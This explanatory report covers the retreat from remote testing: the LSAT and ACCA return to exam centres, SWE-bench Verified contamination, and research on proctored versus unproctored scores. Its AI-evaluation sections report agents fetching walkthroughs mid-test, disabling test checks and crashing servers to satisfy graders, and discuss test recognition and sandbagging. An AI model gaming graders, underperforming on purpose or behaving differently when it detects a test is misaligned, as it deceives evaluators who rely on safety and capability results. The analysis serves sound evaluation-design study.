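# Returning to controlled settings when an evaluation can no longer be trusted

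## What makes an evaluation untrustworthy, and what does a controlled setting change?

An evaluation is a test whose result somebody relies on, such as a law school entrance exam or a trial that helps a government judge whether an AI model is dangerous. Remote, public and unsupervised tests are cheap to run and easy to access, but they are also easier to game. Institutions that stop trusting such a test often move it back to a setting they control.

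The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which law schools use to choose students, became available online during the COVID-19 pandemic. By 2025, cheating rings were hiring people to sit the test, memorise the questions and pass them on for resale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Remote Testing for LSAT Fueled Cheating in China* (2025). In *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, Krinsky announced that the Law School Admission Council, which runs the exam, would send almost all candidates to test centres from August 2026.

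SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and AI developers used it widely to show how well their models write code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some of the tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark.

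In both cases, the questions had leaked. A high score might reflect skill, or it might mean that the test-taker had seen the questions before, and nobody could tell which from the score. OpenAI itself compared the situation to giving students the problems and solutions of an upcoming test.

### The terms

Both tests lost validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Validity depends on how the score is used. A typing test, for example, may be a good way to hire typists but useless for hiring editors. OpenAI's complaint about SWE-bench Verified concerns validity, because the scores increasingly measure how much of the test a model saw in training.

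The evaluation channel is everything that produces a result: the tasks, the setting, the test-taker's access to help, the scoring and the reporting. A fault in any part can make the score unreliable. A controlled setting is a place or computing environment in which the tester decides what the test-taker can see, use and contact. For people, this usually means a test centre with proctoring, which is supervision during the test, either in person or by camera and software. Proctoring a candidate at home through a webcam gives much weaker control, because the candidate still chooses the room, the computer and whatever is outside the camera's view.

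In AI testing, a benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks, used to compare AI systems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal on its own, using tools such as a web browser and deciding on each next step in a loop. Agents are the reason the setting matters so much for AI. An agent with a browser can look up an answer during a test, which a model that can only write text cannot do.

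For an agent, the closest equivalent to an exam hall is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Red-teaming is a less standardised kind of evaluation, in which testers try to make a system fail or behave harmfully to find its faults. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red teams searching for inputs that produce undesirable behaviour. Red-teaming needs controls on the testers as well as the system, because a successful attack can itself be dangerous.

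### Four failures

People use the word "cheating" for several different faults, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Leaked questions, forbidden help, tampered scoring and test recognition each need separate treatment.

Questions leak when test-takers can see them before the test. According to TaxProf Blog (2025), Dave Killoran, who heads the test-preparation company PowerScore, said that a whistleblower had approached him in May 2025 with supposedly stolen material and that he quickly recognised real LSAT questions in it. Test questions usually reach AI models through training. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public code repositories, which many developers also use to train their models. Researchers call this "contamination".

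Faulty problems made the leak worse. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to audit 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found material faults in 59.4%. The automatic checks often demanded a detail that the problem statement never mentioned. One problem required a new parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on that problem included the parameter and roughly the software version that introduced it, both of which come from the project's release notes. A skilled programmer who had never seen the notes would have had little chance of guessing the name, so on problems like this the benchmark came close to measuring only prior exposure.

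A controlled setting can stop some leaks, but only if the tasks are controlled too. Candidates can remember questions after they leave a test centre, and Bloomberg Law mentions rings that use hidden cameras to photograph both in-person and online exams. LSAC has also built new tests by drawing more heavily on sections it had never scored before, according to FindLaw. For AI, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported that the US standards agency NIST opened a testing programme in July 2026 that runs models on data their developers cannot reach. These measures can't make a leaked question secret again, so models tested on SWE-bench Verified would already have the answers, even on a sealed machine.

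An evaluation can become untrustworthy when test-takers get forbidden help during it. According to TaxProf Blog, companies in China found ways around LSAC's remote security that let a stand-in anywhere in the world take the exam under a student's name. AI agents have also got outside help on capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the test-taker must find a hidden string in a simulated system. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the test records of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found agents looking up walkthroughs on the internet.

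They call this "solution contamination", which is a little unfortunate because the term covers both answers learned in training and answers fetched during a test, and these need quite different remedies. Cutting the network connection stops the test-taker from fetching answers but doesn't remove those it has already learned. A controlled setting works best against forbidden help, because its purpose is to limit what the test-taker can use and contact.

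Scoring can also go wrong when the questions stay secret and nobody helps the test-taker. In a human exam, for example, someone might bribe the marker. With AI agents, the weak point is usually the automatic scoring. Hamin and Edelman use the term "grader gaming" for solutions that score well without doing the task as intended. They found agents that passed a coding test by switching off the checks inside it.

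A tester can prevent that trick by keeping the scoring program where the agent cannot alter it. Another of their examples is harder to prevent. Agents in a security test were supposed to exploit a specific flaw, but they instead crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or similar means, and the scoring counted the crash as a success. The agents needed nothing from outside and did not break into anything off limits, so a tighter sandbox would not have helped. The fault was in what the scoring accepted.

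Test recognition is a different problem, in which the test-taker can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. People nearly always know when they are taking an exam, but this does no harm in most exams, because they measure people's best performance and people want to do well. It does matter when a test is meant to predict what someone will do. A driver who keeps to the speed limit beside an examiner may not do so alone. Safety tests of AI models are often meant to predict behavior in this way, and even in a test of dangerous abilities, a low score may be to the model's advantage. Bengio and colleagues call performance below a system's real ability "sandbagging", and they warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release.

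*The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on the gap between test and real use, cites measurements of a model's internal activity that found signs consistent with test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations with the chatbot Claude. Such signs do not prove that the model acted differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also points out that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has done so.

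A controlled setting does not prevent a model from recognizing a test, and may well make recognition easier. Real users give an agent a live internet connection, untidy files and other people to work with. A sealed test environment removes much of that, and each missing element is a possible clue that the agent is being tested. Their absence also makes the test less like real work, even if the model doesn't notice that it is a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the poor match between laboratory results and real-world performance as a persistent difficulty, separately from test recognition.

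SWE-bench Verified has suffered from all four failures. Besides the leak and the signs of test recognition, CAISI's records show that agents succeeded by finding newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. The figures for these failures count different things, and two are lower bounds, so they can't be used to rank the failures. Cutting off internet access would have stopped agents from finding newer versions of the code, but it would not have fixed the leak, which was half of OpenAI's case for dropping the benchmark.

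### What a pass is worth

A small calculation shows how quickly gaming can drain the meaning from a result. Take an invented exam in which 20% of the candidates are competent. Competent candidates pass 90% of the time, and honest incompetent ones pass 10% of the time. An employer wants to know how likely it is that someone who passed is competent. Bayes' rule answers this by dividing the competent passes by all the passes:

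P(competent | pass) = P(pass | competent) × P(competent) / P(pass)

If everyone is honest, competent candidates who pass make up 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of all candidates, and incompetent candidates who pass make up 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

Now suppose a quarter of the incompetent candidates cheat, and cheaters pass 90% of the time. The pass rate among the incompetent rises to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so incompetent candidates who pass now make up 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all candidates.

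0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

With one candidate in five cheating, an employer who trusts a pass will now be wrong more often than right. Cheating barely changes what a fail means, since about 97% of the people who fail are incompetent with or without it. The damage also depends on how rare competence is. If half the candidates were competent, the same amount of cheating would lower the share of passing candidates who are competent from 90% to 75%.

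The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the effects of control. A test centre that stops half of the cheats raises the probability that a candidate who passes is competent back up to 53%. One that stops them all restores it to 69%, provided that it changes nothing else. If the journey and the unfamiliar room reduce the pass rate of competent candidates from 90% to 80%, the probability is 67%, only slightly lower. But twice as many competent people now fail, which an institution will not notice if it looks only at those who passed.

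The formula doesn't depend on why incompetent candidates pass, so it also describes a safety test for AI models if "competent" is replaced with "safe" and "pass" with "behaves well in the test". The cheats are then the models that behave well only when they recognise a test. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that moving to a sealed environment raises the share of unsafe models that recognise the test from a quarter to a half. The probability that a model with a good result is safe then drops from 43% to 31%. For this failure, moving to a controlled setting could leave the tester worse off.

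### Alternatives to retreat

Testers have other options, and most combine one or more of them with some control. One is better detection. Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search old transcripts for cheating, and LSAC puts holds on scores as a security measure, although Krinsky concedes that these can cause long delays. Another is to redesign the tasks. CAISI suggests closing loopholes and stating the rules in the instructions, while OpenAI points to its GDPval benchmark, for which experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers, which is expensive. For human exams, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes permitting AI and scoring what the person adds to its work, an approach so far supported only by simulations. Testers can also drop a test for another. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of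 contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix. However, it reports results on the public part of that benchmark, which could become as contaminated as the test it replaced.

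## Why did examination bodies end remote testing, and what did it cost candidates?

Two large examination bodies sent their candidates back to test centres in 2026. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with students worldwide, withdrew most of its remote exams from March, and LSAC did the same with the LSAT in August. Both had begun testing people at home during the COVID-19 pandemic and gave security as their main reason for stopping. They published little evidence of how much cheating went on, ACCA less than LSAC, and the drawbacks for candidates are easier to see.

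### The LSAT

LSAC made the LSAT digital in North America in September 2019, but candidates still took it in person. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, candidates in the US began taking it at home in May 2020 and those abroad in October. From August 2023, candidates could choose between home and a test centre. WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* reports that roughly 60% chose a centre for the January 2026 test, before LSAC ended that choice.

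LSAC suspended online LSAT testing in mainland China after the October 2025 test because of concerns about cheating. In August, Krinsky wrote in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China* that companies there were becoming "increasingly aggressive" and claimed to offer cheating services for virtually every standardised test. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), summarising a Reuters report, put the price of a nearly perfect LSAT score at $8,000 or more. LSAC offered no in-person LSAT in the mainland, so honest candidates could no longer take the test there either.

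About 500 people took the LSAT in China in the 2024–2025 cycle, an LSAC spokesman told ABA Journal. The damage extended beyond this small group's scores, because a ring that steals questions can sell them to candidates in any country. The spokesman added that LSAC knew the same thing could happen elsewhere.

Six months later LSAC announced the return to test centres for almost everyone. Krinsky supported the decision with one figure on suspected misconduct: remote candidates were only about 40% of test-takers but accounted for the majority of the holds that LSAC places on scores. She did not say how large the majority was, and a lot depends on it. If remote candidates had exactly half of the holds, their rate compared with that of in-person candidates would be:

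(0.5 / 0.4) / (0.5 / 0.6) = 1.5

So a remote candidate was more than one and a half times as likely to have a score held. Krinsky's statement would also fit a ratio of six, which would be the figure if remote candidates had 80% of the holds.

A hold also means only that cheating is suspected. Remote sessions may set off more false alarms, for instance when a connection drops or someone walks into the room. People who plan to cheat will tend to choose the setting where it is easier, so if remote testing ends, some of them may try in a test centre instead. The figure is a fair reason to worry about remote testing, but it doesn't show how much cheating the move to test centres would stop.

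LSAC also argued that home testing caused problems for honest candidates. Krinsky wrote that few candidates have problems that prevent them from finishing the test, but that most of those who do are testing remotely. In August 2023, about 5,000 remote candidates reported problems, including lockouts from the test platform and delays in reaching a proctor, according to JD Journal. That was the first test for which Prometric, which runs the LSAT's test centres, supervised people at home.

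### ACCA

ACCA announced the change in November 2025. PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* (2025) reported that ACCA had emailed every student who had sat a remote exam in the previous 18 months. According to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, it stopped selling remote places for its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its main exams, held four times a year, into centres from March 2026. Both changes exempt countries where ACCA has no exam centre. Its diploma in sustainability stays remote everywhere, perhaps because less depends on it.

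In the FAQ, ACCA says it has concerns about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves". Helen Brand, its chief executive, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were advancing faster than the safeguards against them. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports her view that AI tools had pushed the problem to a "tipping point".

This may well be right, but neither the FAQ nor Brand's quoted remarks include a count of cheats, or even of remote candidates. ACCA says only that the "vast majority" of its students already used centres. Its disciplinary statistics don't show how many students cheated in exams, either at home or overall. ACCA's *Report on Regulation 2026* (2026) records 877 complaints in 2025, up from 752 the year before, and a 34% rise in Disciplinary Committee hearings, but the complaints cover qualified accountants as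 well as students, and many come from clients and employers.

ACCA also had reason to worry about the reputation of a profession that depends on trust. City AM lists a series of exam scandals at large accountancy firms, including a $100m settlement in 2022 between EY and a US regulator over claims that EY auditors had cheated and then misled investigators. These cases show that some accountants cheat in exams, but they involved people who already worked at the firms, so they are weak evidence of how many ACCA students cheated at home.

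VICTVS's *ACCA and the End of Remote Exams* (2026) questions whether remote exams are as risky as people think and calls ACCA's decision to end them "sweeping". VICTVS sells exam services, so it may have a commercial interest. Still, ACCA could have measured the risk, for example by retesting a sample of remote candidates under supervision.

### Travel, seats and fees

LSAC and ACCA make different exceptions to in-person testing. According to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, LSAT candidates can apply to test at home if they live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from a centre with available capacity. ACCA bases its exception on the country, so everyone in a country with any exam centre must use one, however far away it is.

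LSAC checked how many people its rule would affect. In LSAC's podcast *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), Jackie Kumaran, the head of LSAT operations, said that 99.7% of the domestic candidates who took the November 2025 test lived within three hours of a centre, and 93% within one hour. The August 2025 test had 26,559 candidates. In a domestic group of that size, about 80 people would live more than three hours from a centre and about 1,800 between one and three hours. Those 1,800 would bear most of the travel cost because they have a long journey and do not qualify for an exception.

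Kumaran's percentages are based on the distance to any centre, but only centres with space count under the rule. If the nearest centres fill up, more people could qualify.

For ACCA, the evidence on travel comes from complaints that students posted online and PQ magazine collected. Students said that Northern Ireland had one centre, that Devon and Cornwall had none, and that those in Surrey had to go to London or Brighton. One student faced a round trip of 280 miles. The complaints are not a representative sample, because students who lived near a centre had no reason to complain. But ACCA students sit a long series of papers, so many will make the journey repeatedly. At 140 miles each way, that student's journey would also have been too short to meet LSAC's mileage limit, though it might have taken long enough to meet the time limit.

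ACCA has centres in more than 90 countries, and members and students in 180. The exception may therefore cover many countries, but probably only a small share of students, since ACCA says that the vast majority can use a centre. ACCA has also closed a loophole by making students who book a remote exam in one country and take it in another lose both the result and the fee.

The LSAT needed many more test-centre seats. According to ABA Journal, 39% of August 2025 candidates tested remotely, which means about 16,200 used a centre. LSAC aimed to have room for more than 32,000 in August 2026, almost twice as many. Registrations rose by only about 5%, so the planned capacity should have been enough.

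A national surplus of seats does not guarantee every candidate a convenient one. LSAC let people book in the order they had registered. In *Registering for the LSAT date timeslot availability*, a discussion on the test-preparation site 7Sage, one candidate who had registered the day before the deadline found only Wednesday left. Another got the day they wanted but not the time, and said the Las Vegas area had only one centre. These two anonymous comments suggest that some candidates had limited choice, but neither describes finding no seat at all.

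The registration fee rose from $248 to $253, which Krinsky described as less than inflation. That increase understates what the change cost candidates, because it leaves out fuel, hotels and unpaid time off work. A candidate who lives just inside the 180-mile limit has to travel nearly 360 miles there and back, which will usually cost far more than $5. In *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), the law firm Kingsley Napley doubts whether examiners can afford in-person exams in the long term, given the cost of centres, staff and logistics.

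### Disabled candidates

LSAC first decides which adjustments a disabled candidate should have, and then whether the candidate should test at home or in a centre. Kumaran gave the example of a candidate who needs a human reader. They have to speak aloud to each other throughout the exam, which would disturb other candidates in a test centre, so LSAC has such candidates test remotely. Prometric's centres provide a screen reader, voice recognition software and a magnifier. Anyone who relies on a different program has to apply, and LSAC checks it for compatibility and security before allowing it in a remote test.

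These candidates can still test at home but have fewer days to choose from than others. LSAC told remote candidates in its *LSAT Inbox* that they could book only the Friday of the August 2026 test. Anyone who was busy that day could move to a later test, possibly for a fee, but the same restriction would apply.

ACCA's position is less clear. In its FAQ, ACCA answers the question of whether students with additional support needs can take a remote exam instead by saying that it can support them in its exam centres. Yet Kingsley Napley lists medical needs among the grounds for a remote exam, and VICTVS says that ACCA will consider such requests case by case. Both may be right and the FAQ incomplete, in which case a disabled student who relied on it could easily conclude that there was no point in asking. PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!*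 (2025) reports that at least one disabled student was unsure at the time.

### What happened to ACCA pass rates

If many remote candidates had been cheating, pass rates might be expected to fall once they had to sit in an exam hall. Some ACCA students said in advance that they would watch the March 2026 results for this. The table compares pass rates for six papers in March 2025 (ACCA, *March25 exam results*, 2025), in March 2026, the first session after the change (ACCA, 2026), and in June 2026 (ACCA, 2026).

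| Paper | March 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| Financial Reporting | 49% | 50% | 52% |
| Performance Management | 42% | 45% | 41% |
| Financial Management | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Audit and Assurance | 47% | 43% | 47% |
| Strategic Business Leader | 53% | 52% | 51% |
| Simple average | 49.3% | 48.8% | 49.0% |

Pass rates did not fall across the board. The rates for some papers moved in opposite directions in March and moved back in June. PQ magazine's *The ACCA March pass rates are in* (2026) noted that the March rate was the highest since 2010 for Performance Management and the lowest since December 2023 for Audit and Assurance.

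Stable overall pass rates do not show that cheating was rare. Remote candidates were a minority, so even serious cheating among them would barely change the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of candidates sat at home, a fifth of those cheated, and all the cheats passed when only half would have passed honestly. Ending the cheating would then lower the overall pass rate by 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01, or one percentage point. A drop that small would be hard to detect, because pass rates for single papers in the table move by up to four points between sessions. Comparing supervised and unsupervised scores directly would be much more informative.

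ACCA did not lose candidates overall either. It had 92,224 entrants in March 2026, up 1.7% on a year earlier, and 119,662 in June, up 7.2%. But just as a few thousand cheats might not show up in the pass rates, growth on this scale could easily hide a few thousand people who gave up because of the journey.

### The August 2026 LSAT

The first LSAT under the new rules had problems, mostly unrelated to the test venues. Test Ninjas' *Exam Feedback* (2026), a test-preparation company's summary of Reddit posts, describes a display fault that removed the dividers between reading passages for some candidates, several of whom lost track of where one passage ended and the next began. Candidates who contacted LSAC said it confirmed the fault, extended the deadline for complaints and offered retakes to those affected. PowerScore's *August 2026 LSAT Recap* (2026) also mentions formatting errors.

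LSAC had introduced new test software at the same time as it moved candidates into test centres, partly for security reasons. The software seems to have caused the display fault, so candidates testing at home might have experienced it too.

Other complaints concerned the centres. Some candidates waited an hour or more after their start time, and a few met proctors who did not know about their approved adjustments. The ten-minute break included leaving the room and going back through security, which left some people about five minutes to rest. Most of those who posted still found check-in straightforward, and several who had previously tested at home said they preferred the centre. People who post on a forum after an exam are not a random sample, so their posts don't show how common the delays were.

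### Who still tests at home

Remote exams began as a way to reach more people, which is still an argument for them. The testing company ETS launched home versions of the GRE, for graduate school applicants, and of the TOEFL English test in March 2020. According to GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?*, the GMAT, for business schools, followed within weeks. The GMAT's owner said the online exam improved access for disabled people and those living far from a test centre. In October 2020 the first remote bar exam gave roughly 30,000 people a route to a law licence while test centres were shut.

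The case for remote testing was strongest when nobody could use a test centre. Now that centres are open, it makes a large difference to fewer people, but it can still determine whether they take the exam at all. The new US bar exam, which GradPilot describes as in-person by design, was scheduled to launch in July 2026.

Some accountancy and tax bodies have been slower to end remote testing. City AM reports that the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) still allows some online exams, even though it said that reports of cheating were rising. The Association of Taxation Technicians has also kept online exams. According to Kingsley Napley, it explicitly bans AI tools, monitors candidates by webcam and imposes penalties that include disqualification. This approach is cheap and saves candidates a journey, but it works only if webcam monitoring detects those who break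 the rule.

LSAC and ACCA still let some candidates test remotely as exceptions. LSAC promises "heightened security measures" and live human proctors for these candidates. ACCA argues that having fewer remote exams will help it keep its checks effective, which is plausible, since an examiner can watch a small group far more closely than tens of thousands of people. But the exceptions also give determined cheats a reason to apply for one, so the paperwork LSAC requires as proof of distance also serves a security purpose.

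### What a test centre does not stop

Krinsky herself wrote that in-center testing "is not a panacea". Questions can still leak from a supervised room, as they did when the cheating rings used hidden cameras, and locking phones away will not stop a camera small enough to escape a search. A bribed employee could also let in a stand-in or ignore cheating, and the resulting score would be trusted as much as an honest one.

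Examiners therefore need protection against leaks even when every candidate sits in a supervised room. ACCA has for many years used different papers for different sessions on the same day, so that someone who finishes early in one time zone cannot pass the questions to everyone who sits the exam later. The LSAT runs over several days and so has a similar problem, and its candidates do not all receive the same sections. Using several versions makes each stolen question less useful, but examiners have to write many more questions.

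## How far do unsupervised scores differ from supervised ones?

Before chatbots, people scored slightly higher on average without supervision. Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs (2020) pooled 49 studies, covering more than 100,000 people, that compared supervised and unsupervised ability tests. Topaz and Bahl (2026) report in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* that the unsupervised scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the difference would be 3 points, enough to lift an average candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

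Scherrer, Petry and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* that the gap was larger on tests whose answers people could easily look up online. No other feature of a test significantly changed the gap, including the stakes. This is surprising, since people have more reason to cheat when a result matters.

Later studies mostly fit this pattern. Scherrer and colleagues found 14 recent comparisons of scores, mainly from university exams, and nine reported lower scores under supervision. They also found nine studies of intelligence tests, mostly using reasoning puzzles that a search engine can't solve, and five of these studies showed no significant difference.

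Some university courses had much larger gaps. Topaz and Bahl describe Dendir and Maxwell's study of two online courses, in which average exam scores were 18.6 percentage points lower in economics and 13.5 lower in geography when a webcam recorded the students. However, the study compared different groups of students in different terms, and being recorded may have made some of them nervous.

### Do the same students still come out on top?

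An average does not show whether the best students still get the best scores. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, tested this with data from nearly 2,000 students in 18 courses at a US university. In spring 2020, these students took supervised exams in person until the pandemic closed the campus, then unsupervised exams online. The correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.59, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one.

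Even two supervised exams don't agree perfectly, because students have good and bad days and the material changes. In semesters held fully in person, the correlation between exam scores in the first and second halves was 0.74, somewhat higher than the correlation for the online exams. When Chan and Ahn compared only the nine courses for which they had both kinds of semester, the gap was smaller (0.63 online against 0.74 in person) and no longer statistically significant. The disruption of the lockdown may also explain part of the gap.

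The meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.58 in the few studies that tested the same people in both settings, almost the same as Chan and Ahn's 0.59. The meta-analysis interpreted its result as evidence of considerable changes in rank, while Chan and Ahn thought theirs showed that online exams worked. Both readings are defensible. With a correlation of 0.59, a lecturer can tell roughly how a class is doing, but many individual students could still be ranked wrongly.

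Scores in Chan and Ahn's courses also rose by about 5% when exams went online. Newton (2023), in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, attributed the rise to cheating, citing surveys in which roughly a quarter of students admitted cheating in online exams, a share that doubled during lockdown. In their *Reply to Newton* (2023), Chan and Ahn gave other possible causes. Five courses had dropped open-ended questions or used many more multiple-choice ones, two had allowed notes, and eight had given students a longer period to take the exam. They also argued that lecturers can correct a general rise by moving the grade boundaries, so the ranking matters more than the average.

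### Inflation and scrambling

Moving the boundaries works only if everyone's score rises by a similar amount. The table shows five invented candidates who take a supervised test with a pass mark of 60, and two ways their average could rise by 10 points without supervision.

| Candidate | Supervised | Unsupervised: everyone gains 10 | Unsupervised: only Eve cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 90 | 80 |
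| Ben | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Cara | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Dan | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Eve | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Correlation with supervised scores | | 1 | 0 |

If everyone gains 10 points, Dan passes when he shouldn't, and raising the pass mark to 70 corrects this. If only Eve cheats, she goes from last place to first and the correlation falls to zero. Raising the pass mark to 70 would then fail Cara, who is honest and competent, and still pass Eve.

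In a large class, a few cheats do less damage to the correlation, and this is how the meta-analysis and Chan and Ahn can both be right. Suppose that honest students' supervised and unsupervised scores correlate at 0.74. Now let 10% of the class, unrelated to ability, cheat their way to a score two standard deviations above the honest average. The average rises by 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 standard deviations. The cheats' scores carry no information about their ability, and they also widen the spread of scores, so the correlation becomes:

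(0.9 × 0.74) / √(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 2²) = 0.666 / 1.122 ≈ 0.59

These invented cheats reproduce both the small average gain in the meta-analysis and the correlation in Chan and Ahn's courses. A correlation of 0.59 is therefore compatible with one student in ten having a worthless score. Other combinations would fit too, so this doesn't show that 10% of students cheated. A lecturer might tolerate that many worthless scores, but a body that licenses accountants or doctors probably should not.

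### After ChatGPT

Chan and Ahn suggested that cheating might have been common but ineffective, because a student who hasn't studied will struggle to find the right answer in a textbook during an exam. This was plausible in 2020 but is much less so now that a student can paste the question into a chatbot.

In *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations*, Newton and Draper (2025) report that early versions of ChatGPT averaged 54% on multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 averaged 75%, and GPT-4o scored 94% on the UK's medical licensing assessment. Newer models are stronger still. Yet 93 of the 119 UK universities that gave usable answers had used remote online exams in 2023/24, and most of those that described their security used no monitoring.

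*Unmonitored Online Exams* (Lannin, Flinn and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the earliest comparisons after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It compares 153 students in a psychology course who took the multiple-choice final in person in spring 2022 with 160 who took it online and unmonitored a year later. Both groups had taken identical in-person exams during the term. The online group scored significantly higher on the final, but its scores correlated only weakly with those earlier exams, while the in-person group's correlated strongly. Some online students may have used notes or help from friends instead of AI, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

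The most extreme case is from Brown University, where the economist Roberto Serrano gave his class a closed-book, take-home midterm in spring 2026 and then held the final in a supervised room. Topaz and Bahl analysed the scores of the 59 students who finished the course. The students' average fell from 95.7 out of 100 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.06.

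Many people proposed innocent explanations, such as a harder final, less time and more anxiety. Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which these factors lowered every student's expected score by the same amount. Nine in ten of the simulated classes had correlations between 0.43 and 0.72, and none of the 2,000 had a correlation as low as the real class's.

This is strong evidence against a uniform fall, but it doesn't prove cheating. A final that tested very different skills could also have removed the link, and a weak link could easily be missed with only 59 students. The class is also a poor guide to the typical exam. It made the news because its result was extreme, and enrolment had risen from about 30 to 86 after Serrano announced the take-home format, which may have attracted students who hoped to cheat.

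*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, using ALEKS, a maths placement test that more than 400 US institutions use to decide which course new students can take. Some of its questions are word problems that a student can paste into a chatbot. Others require the student to read and manipulate a graph on the screen, which was harder to hand over to AI. Some students take the test under supervision and others don't.

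After ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, rose by 85% without supervision and fell by 25% with it. If students had previously answered half the word problems correctly in both settings, they would now answer about 65% correctly without supervision and 43% with it. The estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in the odds under supervision could be as small as 2%. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and four of them work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of an explanation other than AI use for why the same kind of question became easier at home and harder in a test centre.

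Scores also fell under supervision. Students in a campus test centre could not easily use AI, so Rismanchian and colleagues think scores fell because students had learned less after letting AI do their practice problems. If so, AI is widening the gap by lowering supervised scores as well as raising unsupervised ones, and an institution that brings back supervision can't attribute the whole gap to cheating in the exam.

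Gaps between homework and exam scores are weaker evidence. In *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, Wang, Xia and Ye (2025) report homework averages above 90 and supervised finals averaging between 49 and 79 in university maths courses. They blame AI, which may well have contributed. But the same students averaged between 75 and 91 on their midterms, which were also supervised, so supervision alone can't explain the low finals. The lowest averages on finals came in linear algebra, after the exam moved from calculation to concepts. Correlations between homework and finals ranged from −0.18 to 0.55, but they are hard to interpret when nearly everyone gets close to full marks on homework.

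### What supervision does to honest candidates

Supervision could lower scores even if nobody cheated, because some people find being watched stressful or distracting. Topaz and Bahl cite a review of 562 studies that found a correlation of −0.29 between test anxiety and scores on aptitude and achievement tests. But this correlation compares anxious people with calm ones, and doesn't measure how a person's score changes when they move from a bedroom to an exam hall. Weak students may also be anxious because they expect to do badly.

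Taking a test at home can be stressful too. Newton points out that students have to find a quiet room and a reliable internet connection, so some people could score higher at a test centre.

Scherrer and colleagues measured the effect of webcam supervision. They randomly assigned people who had agreed to be recorded to take an intelligence test with recording (74 people) or without it (75). Another 77 people who had refused recording took the test without it. Supervision had no significant overall effect. The recorded group did slightly worse on memory tasks, where taking notes helps, and better on a creativity task than those who had refused.

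This is mildly reassuring about webcams, but the experiment was small. For any one task, a comparison of two groups of this size would detect a true difference of 0.20 standard deviations only about a quarter of the time. Participants also received the same payment whatever they scored, so they had little reason to cheat or be nervous.

*Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* is a larger study with much higher stakes. In it, 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces took two sets of supervised ability tests and one unsupervised set at home. The home scores agreed with the supervised scores about as well as the two supervised sets agreed with each other. For this kind of test, supervision seems to have had little effect on how candidates ranked, either by stopping cheating or by upsetting honest candidates.

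Serious harm to a small group may not show up in an average, just as a few cheats might not show up in ACCA's pass rates. Disabled candidates may lose time on an unfamiliar computer, particularly if they rely on assistive software they have set up themselves. An average could also hide the benefit to candidates who do better in a test centre, for example because their home is noisy.

Remote proctoring software can also harm honest candidates by flagging them as possible cheats. Some systems use AI to analyse the video, and they might flag a candidate who looks away to think, reads aloud or has a tic. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 candidates cheat, and the software flags 80% of the cheats and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 80 cheats and 95 honest people, so more than half of those flagged would be innocent. If the examiner cancels a score because of a false flag, the candidate is harmed far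 more than they would be by anxiety.

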